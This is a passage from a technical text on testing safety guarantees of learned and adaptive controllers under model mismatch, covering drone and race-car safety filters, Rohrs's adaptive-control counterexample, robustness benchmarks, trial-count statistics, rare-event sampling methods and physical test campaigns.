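For the drone, suppose the designers choose h = z − v²/4, where z is the height and v the descent speed. At 2 m/s the edge of this set is at 1.0 m. They ignore mismatch completely and have the filter enforce ḣ ≥ −5h in the model. A real mismatch of d lowers ḣ by v/2 × d, which is at most d at speeds up to 2 m/s, so the true rate satisfies

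*ḣ ≥ −5h − d*

When h reaches −d/5, the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall further. The drone therefore dips at most 10 cm below the floor with a mismatch of 0.5 m/s² and at most 20 cm with 1.0 m/s².

A sweep can test this limit by plotting the measured depth alongside the line d/5. The drone should stay under the line up to 2.0 m/s², but not at every larger mismatch, because the derivation assumes that the filter can always get the thrust it commands. At 3.0 m/s² the line is at 60 cm, but according to the table, a drone with full thrust from 1.0 m would dip 1.0 m. The sweep should identify the mismatch at which the measured depth crosses the line, since even the weaker guarantee fails beyond that point.

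### A race car with less grip than its filter assumed

The friction experiment in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, mentioned earlier, is a short sweep. The researchers simulated a race car driving at 4.0 m/s on 16 layouts they hadn't used for tuning, and lowered the road friction from 1.0 without retraining the filter.

| Friction | Unsafe, planner alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reached the goal, planner alone | Reached the goal, with filter | Steps with a relaxed safety constraint |
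|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 10 | 13 | 1.4% |
| 0.70 | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 | 6 | 11 | 1.0% |

The last column shows how often the filter relaxed a learned safety constraint. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem with strict steering and acceleration limits, but it can relax the learned constraints at a penalty so that a solution always exists. At the original friction, it relaxed a constraint in 0.16% of steps, so the reduced friction raised the rate by a factor of six to nine.

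The paper interprets the relaxation as absorbing the model error, but it also means that the filter couldn't meet its own safety condition in those steps. Relaxation was less frequent at 0.70 than at 0.85, although the car did worse at 0.70. Frequent relaxation therefore seems to be a sign that the model is wrong, but a poor measure of how dangerous the error is.

The paper reports p = 0.07 for the difference in safety at a friction of 0.70, meaning that a filter with no effect would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Its main experiment used McNemar's test, which counts only the layouts where one version was safe and the other wasn't. If it used the same test here, the filtered car's one failure must have come on a layout that the planner handled safely alone, because p would have been 0.03 if it had come on one of the seven layouts where the planner failed. At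 a friction of 0.85, three failures against none give p = 0.25.

The results suggest that the filter still helps on a slippery road, but 16 layouts are too few to establish a failure rate. No failures in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. The breaking point for these layouts lies somewhere between a friction of 0.85 and 0.70. This may be because one of the filter's constraints limits the predicted sideways acceleration to 0.8 g, which tyres can supply at a friction of 0.85 but not at 0.70. Runs at 0.80 and 0.75 would test this explanation.

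A safety filter can also do harm when its assumptions don't hold. At 6 m/s the front tyres saturate, and the effect of steering on the wall barrier changes sign in the filter's calculation. The filter then steers the car into the wall. The paper also tested an older type of filter, with a barrier from a simple kinematic model that left out tyre saturation and motor lag. This filter was unsafe on 58 of 200 layouts at 3.5 m/s and 70 of 200 at 4.0 m/s, while the planner alone was unsafe on 1 and 12 layouts at those speeds. A sweep should therefore always include runs with the filter switched off, so that the tester can tell when the filter causes the crashes.

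### Rohrs and the omitted dynamics

Friction at least appears in the car's model, so a tester knows to vary it. Dynamics that the designers left out are harder to test for, as control engineers learned in the 1980s from adaptive control. An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains during operation, which makes it an early form of learning-based control. In the late 1970s, several groups proved that such controllers were stable for plants with unknown parameters. (The plant is the machine under control.)

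Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) challenged the assumptions of these proofs in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The proofs required the designer to know an upper limit on the plant's number of poles and its relative degree, which is the number of poles minus the number of zeros and roughly counts the integrations between the command and the output. They also did not account for persistent disturbances. Every real machine has small lags that add poles, so nobody knows these numbers exactly.

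The counterexample appears in full in the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The plant is

*y = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229) × u*

where u is the command, y the output and s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The designer knows about the left-hand factor, which means ẏ = −y + 2u and responds over about a second. The right-hand factor is the omitted part. It is heavily damped and about fifteen times faster, so most engineers would have considered it harmless.

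The controller is meant to make y behave like a first-order system that responds three times as fast as the designer's model. It computes u from y and the reference input r, using one gain for each, and changes each gain at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the signal that the gain multiplies. In the designer's model, the loop is stable however strong the negative feedback from y is, but with the omitted factor included, it becomes unstable once the feedback gain exceeds about 17.

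The controller can reach such gains because of how it adapts. Suppose the error is a sin(ωt + φ) and the signal is b + c sin(ωt). The integral of their product is then

*½ac cos(φ) × t + terms that stay bounded*

so a sine wave that appears in both makes the gain drift steadily, for as long as it lasts. Rohrs and colleagues simulated several inputs:

| Reference input | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
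|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin(8t) | None | No instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin(16.1t) | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin(8t) | Unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Unstable after a very slow drift |

They chose 16.1 radians per second because at that frequency the plant's output lags the command by 180 degrees, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign and reinforce the error. The results in the last two rows don't depend on this lag; the output seems to settle, but one gain keeps drifting until the loop becomes unstable.

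The drift is hard to detect in testing because the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving that disturbance quadruples the time to instability, so the system may pass a test of any fixed length if the disturbance is small enough. A sweep of an adaptive controller therefore has to record the gains as well as the output and include some very long runs.

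The plant violated the assumptions of the stability theorems, so none of this refuted them. The dispute was about whether anyone should rely on the theorems. The 1982 paper concludes that a physical system under these algorithms "will eventually become unstable". The 1985 version says, more mildly, that instability is "likely to result" and accepts that reference inputs with enough low-frequency content can sometimes prevent it.

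### How adaptive control replied

The journal printed a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, directly after the 1985 paper. He accepted the simulation results and explained them. A constant reference can't determine two gains, because many pairs of gains produce the same steady output. These pairs lie on a line, and a disturbance pushes the gains along it. A sinusoidal reference determines a single pair, but whether the gains stay near it depends on the frequency. Åström's advice was "don't fit a model to bad data", and he suggested monitoring whether the input is informative enough, and otherwise adding small test signals or switching adaptation off.

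Other researchers changed the adaptation rule, for example by making the gains decay towards zero. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues, 2010) reports that these changes weakened the adaptation and couldn't always prevent drift predictably. Xargay and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may have judged the changes a little harshly.

In a later reply, *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) limit the feedback gain directly. They cap it at 16.7 in Rohrs's example, just below the point of instability, and prove that the output then stays bounded for any bounded reference input. In their simulation with the 16.1 radian input, the gain took 1,377.5 seconds to drift to the cap and then stayed there, so a twenty-minute test would have ended before the cap had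 any effect. When they removed the cap, the system became unstable.

This answers much of the original objection, but the proof covers a controller that adapts only one of Rohrs's two gains, with no output disturbance. Choosing the cap also requires some knowledge of the omitted dynamics, because they determine the limit of about 17. Hussain and colleagues have in effect replaced an assumption that no real plant satisfies with a bound that an engineer can try to check. A bounded output also isn't enough for a drone above a floor, which has to stay within a particular bound.

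A proof of robustness can also cover too little to be useful. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes a general solution from 1988 that guarantees only negligible robustness, because its error bounds grow so fast with the parameter uncertainty. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) obtains stronger guarantees for a special class of omitted dynamics. It leaves open which nonlinear systems allow adaptive control to achieve the same.

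Newer learning-based methods have the same problem. Some robust adaptive barrier functions assume that the mismatch is a known matrix multiplied by an unknown constant vector, and *Neural Barriers* points out that their guarantees fail if the matrix describes the machine poorly. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows the model to omit a term of size at most δ(1 + ‖Y‖ + ‖U‖), where Y and U contain outputs and commands, and its stability result holds for δ up to a threshold δ₀. If the model is a neural network, making it deeper or wider may reduce δ but can also reduce δ₀, and the paper leaves the size of this effect to future research. A more accurate model could therefore have a smaller margin between δ and δ₀, so engineers should repeat the sweep whenever they enlarge the network.

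### What the benchmarks perturb

A benchmark lets different teams test their controllers on the same perturbations. Xargay and colleagues turned Rohrs's example into a benchmark for real aircraft. They flew a small uncrewed plane with a commercial autopilot and an adaptive controller on top, and used software to insert extra dynamics between the plane's response and the adaptive controller. One version added lag within the plane's normal range of frequencies, another imitated a flexible airframe, and a third locked the left aileron. They first flew a conventional adaptive controller to check that the set-up reproduced the instability Rohrs had found, and so could expose a failing controller. They report that their own controller remained stable, but the evidence would be stronger if another team had run the test.

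Two software suites cover more kinds of perturbation. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2022) built *safe-control-gym* to compare control engineering methods with reinforcement learning. It simulates a cart with a pole and two simplified quadrotors, and can disturb the commands, the state measurements, and the masses and inertias. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust-Gymnasium*, which has more than sixty tasks and can disrupt the policy's observations, rewards and actions, as well as the environment. They tested both standard and robust reinforcement learning algorithms and found significant weaknesses in each.

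| Benchmark | What it perturbs | How it chooses the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Rohrs's example | Omitted dynamics, reference input, output disturbance | By analysing the control loop |
| Flight version | Inserted dynamics, a locked aileron | By measuring the plane's frequency response; failures set by hand |
| *safe-control-gym* | Commands, measurements, masses and inertias | User settings, or a trained adversary |
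| *Robust-Gymnasium* | Observations, rewards, actions, environment | Random noise, shifted parameters, or an adversary |

None of these perturbations is a worst case in the sense used in robust safety guarantees. Random noise is the furthest from it, and even a trained adversary may fail to find the worst disturbance. Rohrs's 16.1 radians per second comes from an analysis of that particular loop, and another controller on the same plant could be more vulnerable at a different frequency. Perturbed rewards can impair training, but they don't affect whether a drone hits the floor once its policy is fixed.

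A tester could get much closer to a true worst case on the smallest tasks in *safe-control-gym*. The suite gives access to the equations of motion, and its simplest quadrotor moves only up and down, so its state is height and vertical speed. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute the most harmful disturbance for a system this small, apart from a grid error that the tester can reduce. Repeating the computation for increasingly large disturbances would show how large they can get before no controller could keep the quadrotor safe. Comparing that limit with the disturbance size at which a learned controller fails would separate the controller's weakness from the task's difficulty, which a success rate under random noise can't do.

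## What a run of successful trials proves

Successful trials can't prove a worst-case guarantee, but they can limit how often a controller fails. Suppose the true failure rate is e or higher and the trials are independent. Each trial then succeeds with a probability of at most 1 − e, and N trials all succeed with a probability of at most (1 − e)ᴺ. If that is no more than δ, the tester can claim a failure rate below e with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for N gives

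*N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e)*

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it takes 299 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%, and almost three million to show that it is below one in a million. The 95% means that a controller with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass 299 trials in a row at most 5% of the time.

Ten successful runs in a row rule out only failure rates above about 26%. In the sim-to-real study described earlier, the controllers were supposed to succeed in at least 99% of scenarios. The 10 successes on the four-legged robot are far too few to check this, and so are the 40 on the Robotarium, which rule out only failure rates above 7%.

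Corso and colleagues give a different formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, in which the error probability is at most 2exp(−2Ne²). It is valid but requires far more trials than necessary when failures are rare. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes 18,445 clean trials. They also describe a Bayesian version, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it after each trial. If the starting belief treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 298 clean trials give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. A different starting belief will change the number of trials needed.

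### When some trials fail

With k failures in N trials, the exact binomial interval contains every failure rate that the result doesn't make too surprising. Its upper end is the rate p at which k or fewer failures have a probability of δ/2:

*sum from i = 0 to k of C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ/2*

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N trials. The lower end of the interval is the failure rate at which the probability of k or more failures is δ/2. One failure in 299 trials gives a 95% interval from 0.0085% to 1.85%. The simulated race car on the slippery road failed on one of 16 layouts with its filter on, which gives an interval from 0.2% to 30%.

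A tester who only needs an upper limit can use δ in place of δ/2. Supporting a failure rate below 1% then takes 473 trials if one fails, 628 if two fail and 773 if three fail.

### The rate belongs to the conditions sampled

The drone with the coding error starts braking at 0.67 m instead of the correct 0.80 m, and it crashes if a steady downward push exceeds 1.0 m/s². Suppose a tester flies it 3,000 times in mild weather, where the steady push on each flight is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². A crash then needs a push of more than five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million flights. The drone will almost certainly pass all 3,000 trials, and the tester can correctly claim a failure rate below 0.1%.

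The robust safety guarantee is still false, because it covers every push up to 1.5 m/s² and the drone crashes in a flight with a push of 1.2 m/s². The claimed rate also applies only to mild weather. If the standard deviation rises to 0.5 m/s², the same drone crashes on about 2% of flights.

A mismatch bound defines which disturbances are possible but not how probable they are. To state a failure rate, the tester has to add a distribution and justify it, for example with wind records from the places where the drone will fly.

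### Choosing and certifying a bound with the same data

The trial-count formula applies to something the tester fixed before the trials. The scenario approach lets a tester use the same data to choose a bound and certify it. Suppose the tester has N random measurements of the mismatch and wants a bound of the form a + b × v, where v is the descent speed. The tester picks the line with the lowest average height that lies on or above every measurement.

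This is a convex optimisation problem with two adjustable numbers, a and b. For a problem with d adjustable numbers, the probability that the chosen bound misses more than a share e of new measurements is at most

*sum from i = 0 to d − 1 of C(N, i) eⁱ(1 − e)ᴺ⁻ⁱ*

With d = 1 this is (1 − e)ᴺ, as before. With d = 2 it equals the probability of at most one failure, so the line needs 473 measurements to cover 99% of new ones with 95% confidence. Each further adjustable number raises the required number of measurements by as much as allowing one more failure would.

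The theorem assumes that the problem is convex and has a unique solution, and that old and new measurements are independent draws from one distribution. Like a conformal bound, it does not require smoothness. The gap measured on the Robotarium is an example with d = 1. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem can't certify a network from the data used to train it.

### Importance sampling

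Plain random trials waste nearly all their effort when failures are rare. In mild weather, the faulty drone would need about 35 million simulated flights to produce ten crashes. Importance sampling instead draws disturbances from a proposal distribution q that makes failures common, then corrects for this with weights. If p is the real distribution, the estimate is

*failure rate ≈ (1/N) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed*

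For the drone, the tester could centre the pushes on 1.0 m/s² and keep the standard deviation of 0.2. About half of the simulated flights then crash. A push of exactly 1.0 m/s² is about 268,000 times as likely under q as under p, so a crash at that push counts as 1/268,000 of a crash. With 1,000 simulations, the estimate has a standard error of about 7.5%. Plain sampling would need about 600 million simulations to match that.

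The tester has to know p, and the proposal q must be positive wherever a failure can occur. Corso and colleagues show that the best proposal generates only failures, in proportion to their probability under p, but constructing it requires already knowing the failure rate. The left-turn study described earlier approximated this proposal by working backwards from collisions. The cross-entropy method, used earlier to search for failures, can also approximate it if the tester weights the failures it finds.

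Importance sampling can give a precise but wrong answer if q gives too little probability to some of the failures. If the drone also hits a ceiling whenever a steady upward push exceeds 0.9 m/s², the true failure rate is about 13 times as high. The proposal centred on a downward push of 1.0 m/s² gives such upward pushes a nonzero probability, but one so small that no realistic number of simulations would produce one. The estimate and its standard error would therefore stay the same. Corso and colleagues recommend checking for very large weights, which reveal many bad proposals, but here the check would find nothing because the runs with large weights never occur.

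### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not need a proposal distribution. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes how the method expresses a very small probability as a product of larger ones. Each factor is the chance that a run's margin falls below one threshold, given that it has fallen below the previous one. The tester can set the thresholds during the test by discarding a fixed share of the runs at each stage.

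*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies the method to self-driving cars. The tester simulates N runs, discards those that stay above the threshold, and replaces them with copies of the survivors. Each copy keeps the dangerous first part of its run, and the simulator reruns the rest with new random disturbances. The drone's push is constant, so it has no later part to vary. The tester instead makes small random changes to the push, using a rule that preserves the original distribution past the current threshold.

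If each stage discards half of the runs, the faulty drone in mild weather needs 21 stages, after which about 60% of the remaining runs are crashes. The estimated crash probability is 0.5²¹ × 0.6, or about 2.9 in ten million. With 1,000 runs per stage, splitting takes about 11,500 simulations, and the standard error is 15% of the estimate at best. Splitting is less efficient than the well-chosen proposal, but the tester doesn't have to know in advance which pushes cause crashes. If the margin also measures the distance to the ceiling, splitting should find both kinds of crash.

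The method works only if the margin shrinks before a failure. If the flight software freezes at one particular speed, runs just short of that speed look safe, so the tester will discard many of them. The 2024 paper notes that splitting, unlike adaptive importance sampling, is guaranteed to converge as N grows without limit, but this guarantee doesn't bound the error for a finite number of runs.

### Dividing the input space

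When the searches in earlier sections find no violation, a tester can conclude little. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that estimates what share of the input space contains failures. Part-X starts with a box of possible inputs, runs simulations in it and fits a Gaussian process to the margins. If the process predicts a margin above zero throughout the box, with an allowance for uncertainty, Part-X classifies the box as safe. If the predicted margin is below zero throughout, it classifies the box as failing. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and repeats the procedure on each half with a separate Gaussian process. It continues to sample the classified boxes and can reverse an earlier decision.

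Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The inputs were the starting roll, pitch and yaw, and the aircraft had to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. They ran Part-X 50 times at each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared it with 250,000 uniformly random simulations. They report the volume of the failing region, which is given in the table as a fraction of the volume of the whole input box, about 0.0129 cubic radians.

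| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a failure | Estimated share of failing inputs | Upper confidence limit | Failures in random sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 5.3% | 5.4% | Yes |
| 2,338.0 | 35 of 50 | 380 per million | 930 per million | Yes |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 260 per million | 720 per million | No |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 240 per million | 680 per million | No |
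| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0.3 per million | 3.7 per million | No |

In a published benchmark, as with the drone, all 250,000 random simulations at 2,338.4 feet passed although failures existed. The random result was still sound as a statistical claim, since the zero-failure formula puts the upper limit on the failing share at 12 per million, not zero. Part-X found failures that random sampling missed, but its upper limit is about 60 times as high, and even its estimate of 260 per million is far above the limit from random sampling. At 2,350 feet, Part-X gives a tighter limit, about a third of the random one.

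That lower limit depends on the Gaussian processes. The theory assumes that the system is deterministic, the margin is smooth within regions of the input space, and the parameters of the Gaussian processes are known. In practice Part-X estimates these parameters from the data, so the problem with length scales in safe Bayesian optimization can also occur here. The estimate of 240 per million at 2,338.5 feet probably reflects uncertainty in the fit. The lowest altitude the search found rises by about one foot for each extra foot of starting altitude, which puts the last failures near 2,338.44 feet.

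The estimate is a share of the box's volume, so it equals a failure probability only if all inputs in the box are equally likely. The F-16 test had only three inputs. For a drone with a separate push in each of 25 time steps, cutting every dimension once would produce about 34 million boxes.

### Applying the results to a different system

These methods describe the system the tester sampled, which is usually a simulator. To draw conclusions about the real machine, the tester needs to know how much its behavior can differ from the simulator's. Suppose a drone's lowest simulated point is 0.20 m above the floor. If the real drone is never more than 0.15 m from its simulated path, it stays at least 0.05 m above the floor.

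*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) extends this argument to random behaviour. It scores each run by the negative of its margin and measures risk by the value-at-risk, here the score that 90% of runs don't exceed. A negative value means that at least 90% of runs are safe. If the two systems' paths always stay within a distance Δ of each other, the value-at-risk can rise by at most Δ. A second theorem replaces Δ with the risk of the distance, so a few pairs of runs that drift far apart affect the bound less.

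Their first test used six neural-network controllers for a small race car in a hallway, with 50,000 simulated runs for each controller under each of three models of the car's laser scanner. With ideal readings, all six had a negative value-at-risk. With a scanner model learned from real readings, all six values were between 0.05 and 0.12, and the controller that had the lowest risk with ideal readings had the highest. They also used runs in which the scanner lost five of its 21 rays to bound the risk under the learned model. The bounds from the second theorem were correct but 12 to 21 times as high as the measured values.

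In the second test, four controllers steered an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. Cleaveland and colleagues simulated each controller 5,000 times on a simple model and 300 times in a detailed physics engine, which stood in for the real vehicle. The controllers differed in the range of distances defined as safe during training.

| Safe range in training | Value-at-risk, simple model | Value-at-risk, physics engine | Bound from the second theorem |
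|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | 5.2 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 28.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | 7.3 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | 5.7 |

The bounds were all positive, so they couldn't certify even the three controllers that were safe by this measure in the physics engine. They did identify the worst controller, as the simple model already had.

Two details weaken the evidence further. The second theorem assumes that the risk of a sum never exceeds the sum of the risks, which isn't generally true of value-at-risk. If 90% of simulated runs stay below one limit and 90% of path differences stay below another, only 80% of runs are guaranteed to satisfy both. The paper also uses a quantile above the 90th to get 95% confidence, but with 300 runs its formula adds 16 percentage points, which puts the quantile above 100%. The values reported for the physics engine therefore can't be the upper limits the formula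 defines. An exact binomial calculation would have worked, using the 279th smallest of the 300 costs.

Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the distance between paths requires runs of the second system, which a tester could use to estimate that system's risk directly.

### A probability bound for a Segway

Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, combined a worst-case search in simulation with random trials on hardware. They tested a model predictive controller that steered a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, to goals while avoiding obstacles. The Segway's tilt had to stay below 0.7 radians for 10 seconds. Each test case specified two goals on a 5 × 5 grid and the time at which the Segway switched from one to the other.

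The researchers ran 300 pairs of simulated and real Segway trials and found that the tilt differed by at most 0.125 in 95% of the pairs. They then used Bayesian optimization to search the simulator for the worst test case. The smallest margin to the tilt limit was 0.225, found after about 125 simulations, and 175 more didn't lower it. Because this margin is larger than the 0.125 difference, their theorem gives a probability of at least 95% that the real Segway stays within its limit in any test case. They ran the worst case seven times on the real Segway, and the tilt stayed within the limit each time.

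Seven runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 35%, so the claim of 95% depends almost entirely on the 300 pairs. If 15 of those pairs exceeded 0.125, the exact upper limit on the rate of such pairs is about 7.6%, and the supported probability falls from 95% to about 92%. The theorem also requires the simulator to be this accurate in every test case. A pooled sample shows only its average accuracy, and the simulator may well be less accurate in the hardest cases. Akella and colleagues also assume that the search found the true minimum.

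The paper's definition of the difference also squares the tilt error without taking a square root, which is probably a misprint. If the definition is correct as printed, 0.125 would mean a tilt difference of 0.35 radians, which is more than the margin.

Despite these gaps, the design uses hardware time well. The search for bad cases runs in the simulator, and every hardware pair helps estimate one number, the simulator's error. The same 300 hardware runs spread over thousands of test cases would provide little evidence about any one case.

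### How a test campaign can invalidate its own numbers

The trial-count formula assumes that the tester fixed N in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials to support a failure rate below 1%, sees one failure, and extends the campaign to 473 trials, the correct number for one failure. After a second failure the tester extends it to 628 trials, and after a third to 773. Each number would be correct if chosen in advance, but extending the campaign gives the controller four chances to pass. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 1% will pass about 11% of the time, rather than the intended 5%, and further extensions raise this figure. The tester can avoid the problem by keeping to the original plan or by using a test that remains valid whenever the trials stop.

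If a controller fails on case 212 and its engineers fix that failure, a clean second run on the same cases shows that they fixed case 212, but it doesn't support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, because the engineers knew the cases when they designed the new version. To support that claim, the new version has to pass 299 new cases.

Even without repairs, choosing the best of several versions distorts the result. If 20 versions all have a failure rate of 1% and each gets its own 299 trials, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes. If the 20 versions are fixed in advance, the tester can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which raises the requirement to 597 clean trials per version.

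Passes from a falsification search don't count towards N either, because the search selects its cases rather than drawing them at random from the conditions in which the machine will operate.

Correlated trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose a tester makes 30 flights on each of 10 days. If the day's wind alone decides whether the drone crashes, 300 flights without a crash provide only as much evidence as 10 independent flights, and the upper limit on the crash probability is 26% instead of 1%. Usually the dependence is weaker. With m flights per day and a correlation of r between flights on the same day, a common approximation divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r to get the equivalent number of independent flights. A correlation of 0.1 reduces the 300 flights to about 77, which raises the upper limit to about 3.8%. The tester would learn more by spreading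 the 300 flights over 100 days, with three flights per day.

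## Tests on physical machines

In a simulator, the tester sets the mismatch and knows its value at every moment. On a physical machine, the model's existing errors add to whatever mismatch the tester introduces, so the tester has to measure the total. If a drone's guarantee covers mismatch up to 1.5 m/s² and the drone crashes in a gust of unknown strength, the tester can't tell whether the guarantee failed or didn't apply.

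### Adding a known mismatch

| Perturbation | How to apply it | How to measure it | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Bolt a weight near the centre of mass | Weigh the machine and record its acceleration at full thrust | Hanging the weight on a string, which adds a swing |
| Wind | Use a fan | Mount the machine on a force sensor in the airflow | Treating airspeed as force: 10% more airspeed gives about 21% more force |
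| Pulling force | Use a winch or a constant-force spring | Put a force sensor in the line | Missing the short jerk when a slack line tightens |
| Friction | Lay a slippery surface | Drag the machine with locked wheels and divide the force by its weight | Measuring once, although dust and wear change the surface |
| Delay | Hold commands back in software | Time the gap between a command and the measured thrust | Counting only the added delay |
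| Sensor fault | Change the readings on their way to the controller | Log the readings before and after the change | Letting the emergency stop use the changed readings |

Before adding weight to a drone to create model mismatch, a tester has to measure the unmodified drone, because any mismatch it already has counts toward the bound. For example, bolting a 120 g weight to a 1 kg drone reduces the 13.81 m/s² that full thrust provides by 13.81 × 0.12/1.12 = 1.48 m/s², which is almost the whole bound. If the unmodified drone already brakes 0.4 m/s² worse than its model, the same weight puts it outside the bound, and the heaviest weight the tester can use is just under 90 g.

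If the measured mismatch can be wrong by 0.1 m/s², as with the speed sensor described earlier, a tester must aim for at most 1.4 m/s² to be certain of staying inside the bound. At that mismatch, a drone that starts braking at 0.80 m stops with 3 cm to spare. The trial would therefore not reveal a 2 cm error in the edge of the safe set, which a simulated search could find.

Delays and sensor faults are the easiest perturbations to control because software can repeat them exactly. But software injects only the faults that the testers thought of.

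### Limiting the damage

If the virtual floor is 1 m above the real one, a drone that starts braking 0.80 m above the virtual floor has 1.80 m to stop in. That is enough to stop from 2 m/s as long as the mismatch stays below about 2.9 m/s². Trials with a larger mismatch need a net or a slack tether, and the tether's weight counts as payload. Raising the mismatch in small steps, as in a simulated sweep, also makes the first violation likely to be mild.

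An emergency stop can hide violations. If a safety pilot takes over at 1.1 m because the drone looks as if it will drop below the virtual floor at 1.0 m, the tester should report the trial as undecided. Setting the takeover height below the virtual floor avoids this problem. After any hard landing, the tester should measure the unmodified drone again, because the landing may have bent a propeller, which would change the mismatch in every later trial.

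### Twelve neural controllers in a hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) compares formal verification with physical trials on the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car. The car drove at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 m/s, through a hallway with a right-angled turn. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser rays. Ten times a second, a neural network received 21 of these distances and set the steering angle. The researchers trained twelve such networks by reinforcement learning, six with the DDPG algorithm and six with TD3, a later variant designed for more stable training.

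The researchers used a tool called Verisig to check twelve controllers. It rewrites the network as a set of differential equations with switches, joins it to the models of the car and the LiDAR, and computes a region that contains every state the car can reach. The safety property was that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second run, from any starting position in a range 20 cm wide. The computed region grows quickly when the starting position is uncertain, so they cut the range into slices of 0.5 cm and verified each one separately. Where that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm. Verification succeeded for ten controllers. For the other two, the tool had not finished after ten hours on the narrowest slices, which leaves open whether they are safe.

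Each controller then drove 20 runs of seven seconds each in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The researchers covered most of the reflective surfaces for ten of the runs and left them exposed for the other ten. When a surface reflects a ray away from the LiDAR, the sensor registers open space in that direction even if there is a wall. The table gives the number of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall.

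| Controller | Network size | Verified (slice width) | Safe, covered | Safe, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 1 | 64 × 64 | Yes (0.2 cm) | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG 2 | 64 × 64 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG 3 | 64 × 64 | No | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 1 | 128 × 128 | Yes (0.2 cm) | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 2 | 128 × 128 | Yes (0.2 cm) | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 3 | 128 × 128 | No | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 1 | 64 × 64 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 8 | 9 |
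| TD3 2 | 64 × 64 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 3 | 64 × 64 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 1 | 128 × 128 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 2 | 128 × 128 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 3 | 128 × 128 | Yes (0.5 cm) | 9 | 9 |

In all, 109 of 120 runs were safe with the surfaces covered and 72 of 120 with them exposed. The first controller in the table had passed verification and was safe in nine of ten runs in the covered hallway, but it crashed in all ten once the surfaces were exposed.

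In the covered hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs (90%) and the unverified ones in 19 of 20 (95%). These counts don't show a correlation in the usual sense, though Ivanov and colleagues conclude from them that "the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance". With the surfaces exposed, the verified controllers did better, with 64 safe runs of 100 against 8 of 20, but the unverified figure comes from only two controllers, one safe in eight runs and the other in none.

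The preprint by Ivanov and colleagues lists only seven controllers as verified, and it gives nine safe exposed runs, not five, for one of the TD3 controllers. With controllers grouped by that list, the covered hallway again shows almost no difference, with 64 of 70 runs safe for verified controllers and 45 of 50 for unverified ones. In the exposed hallway, the results are 47 of 70 and 29 of 50.

The verified controllers mostly behaved as predicted when the hallway resembled the model, but the proof covers every run from the stated range, and ten of the 100 covered runs ended with the car hitting a wall. According to the paper, LiDAR faults caused these crashes too, because covering the surfaces did not remove every reflection. If so, the theorem still holds, but its assumption about the sensor was false. The real number of violations may also be higher than ten, because the verified property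 required a clearance of 0.3 m, while the researchers counted a run as unsafe only if the car touched a wall.

### Deleting five rays

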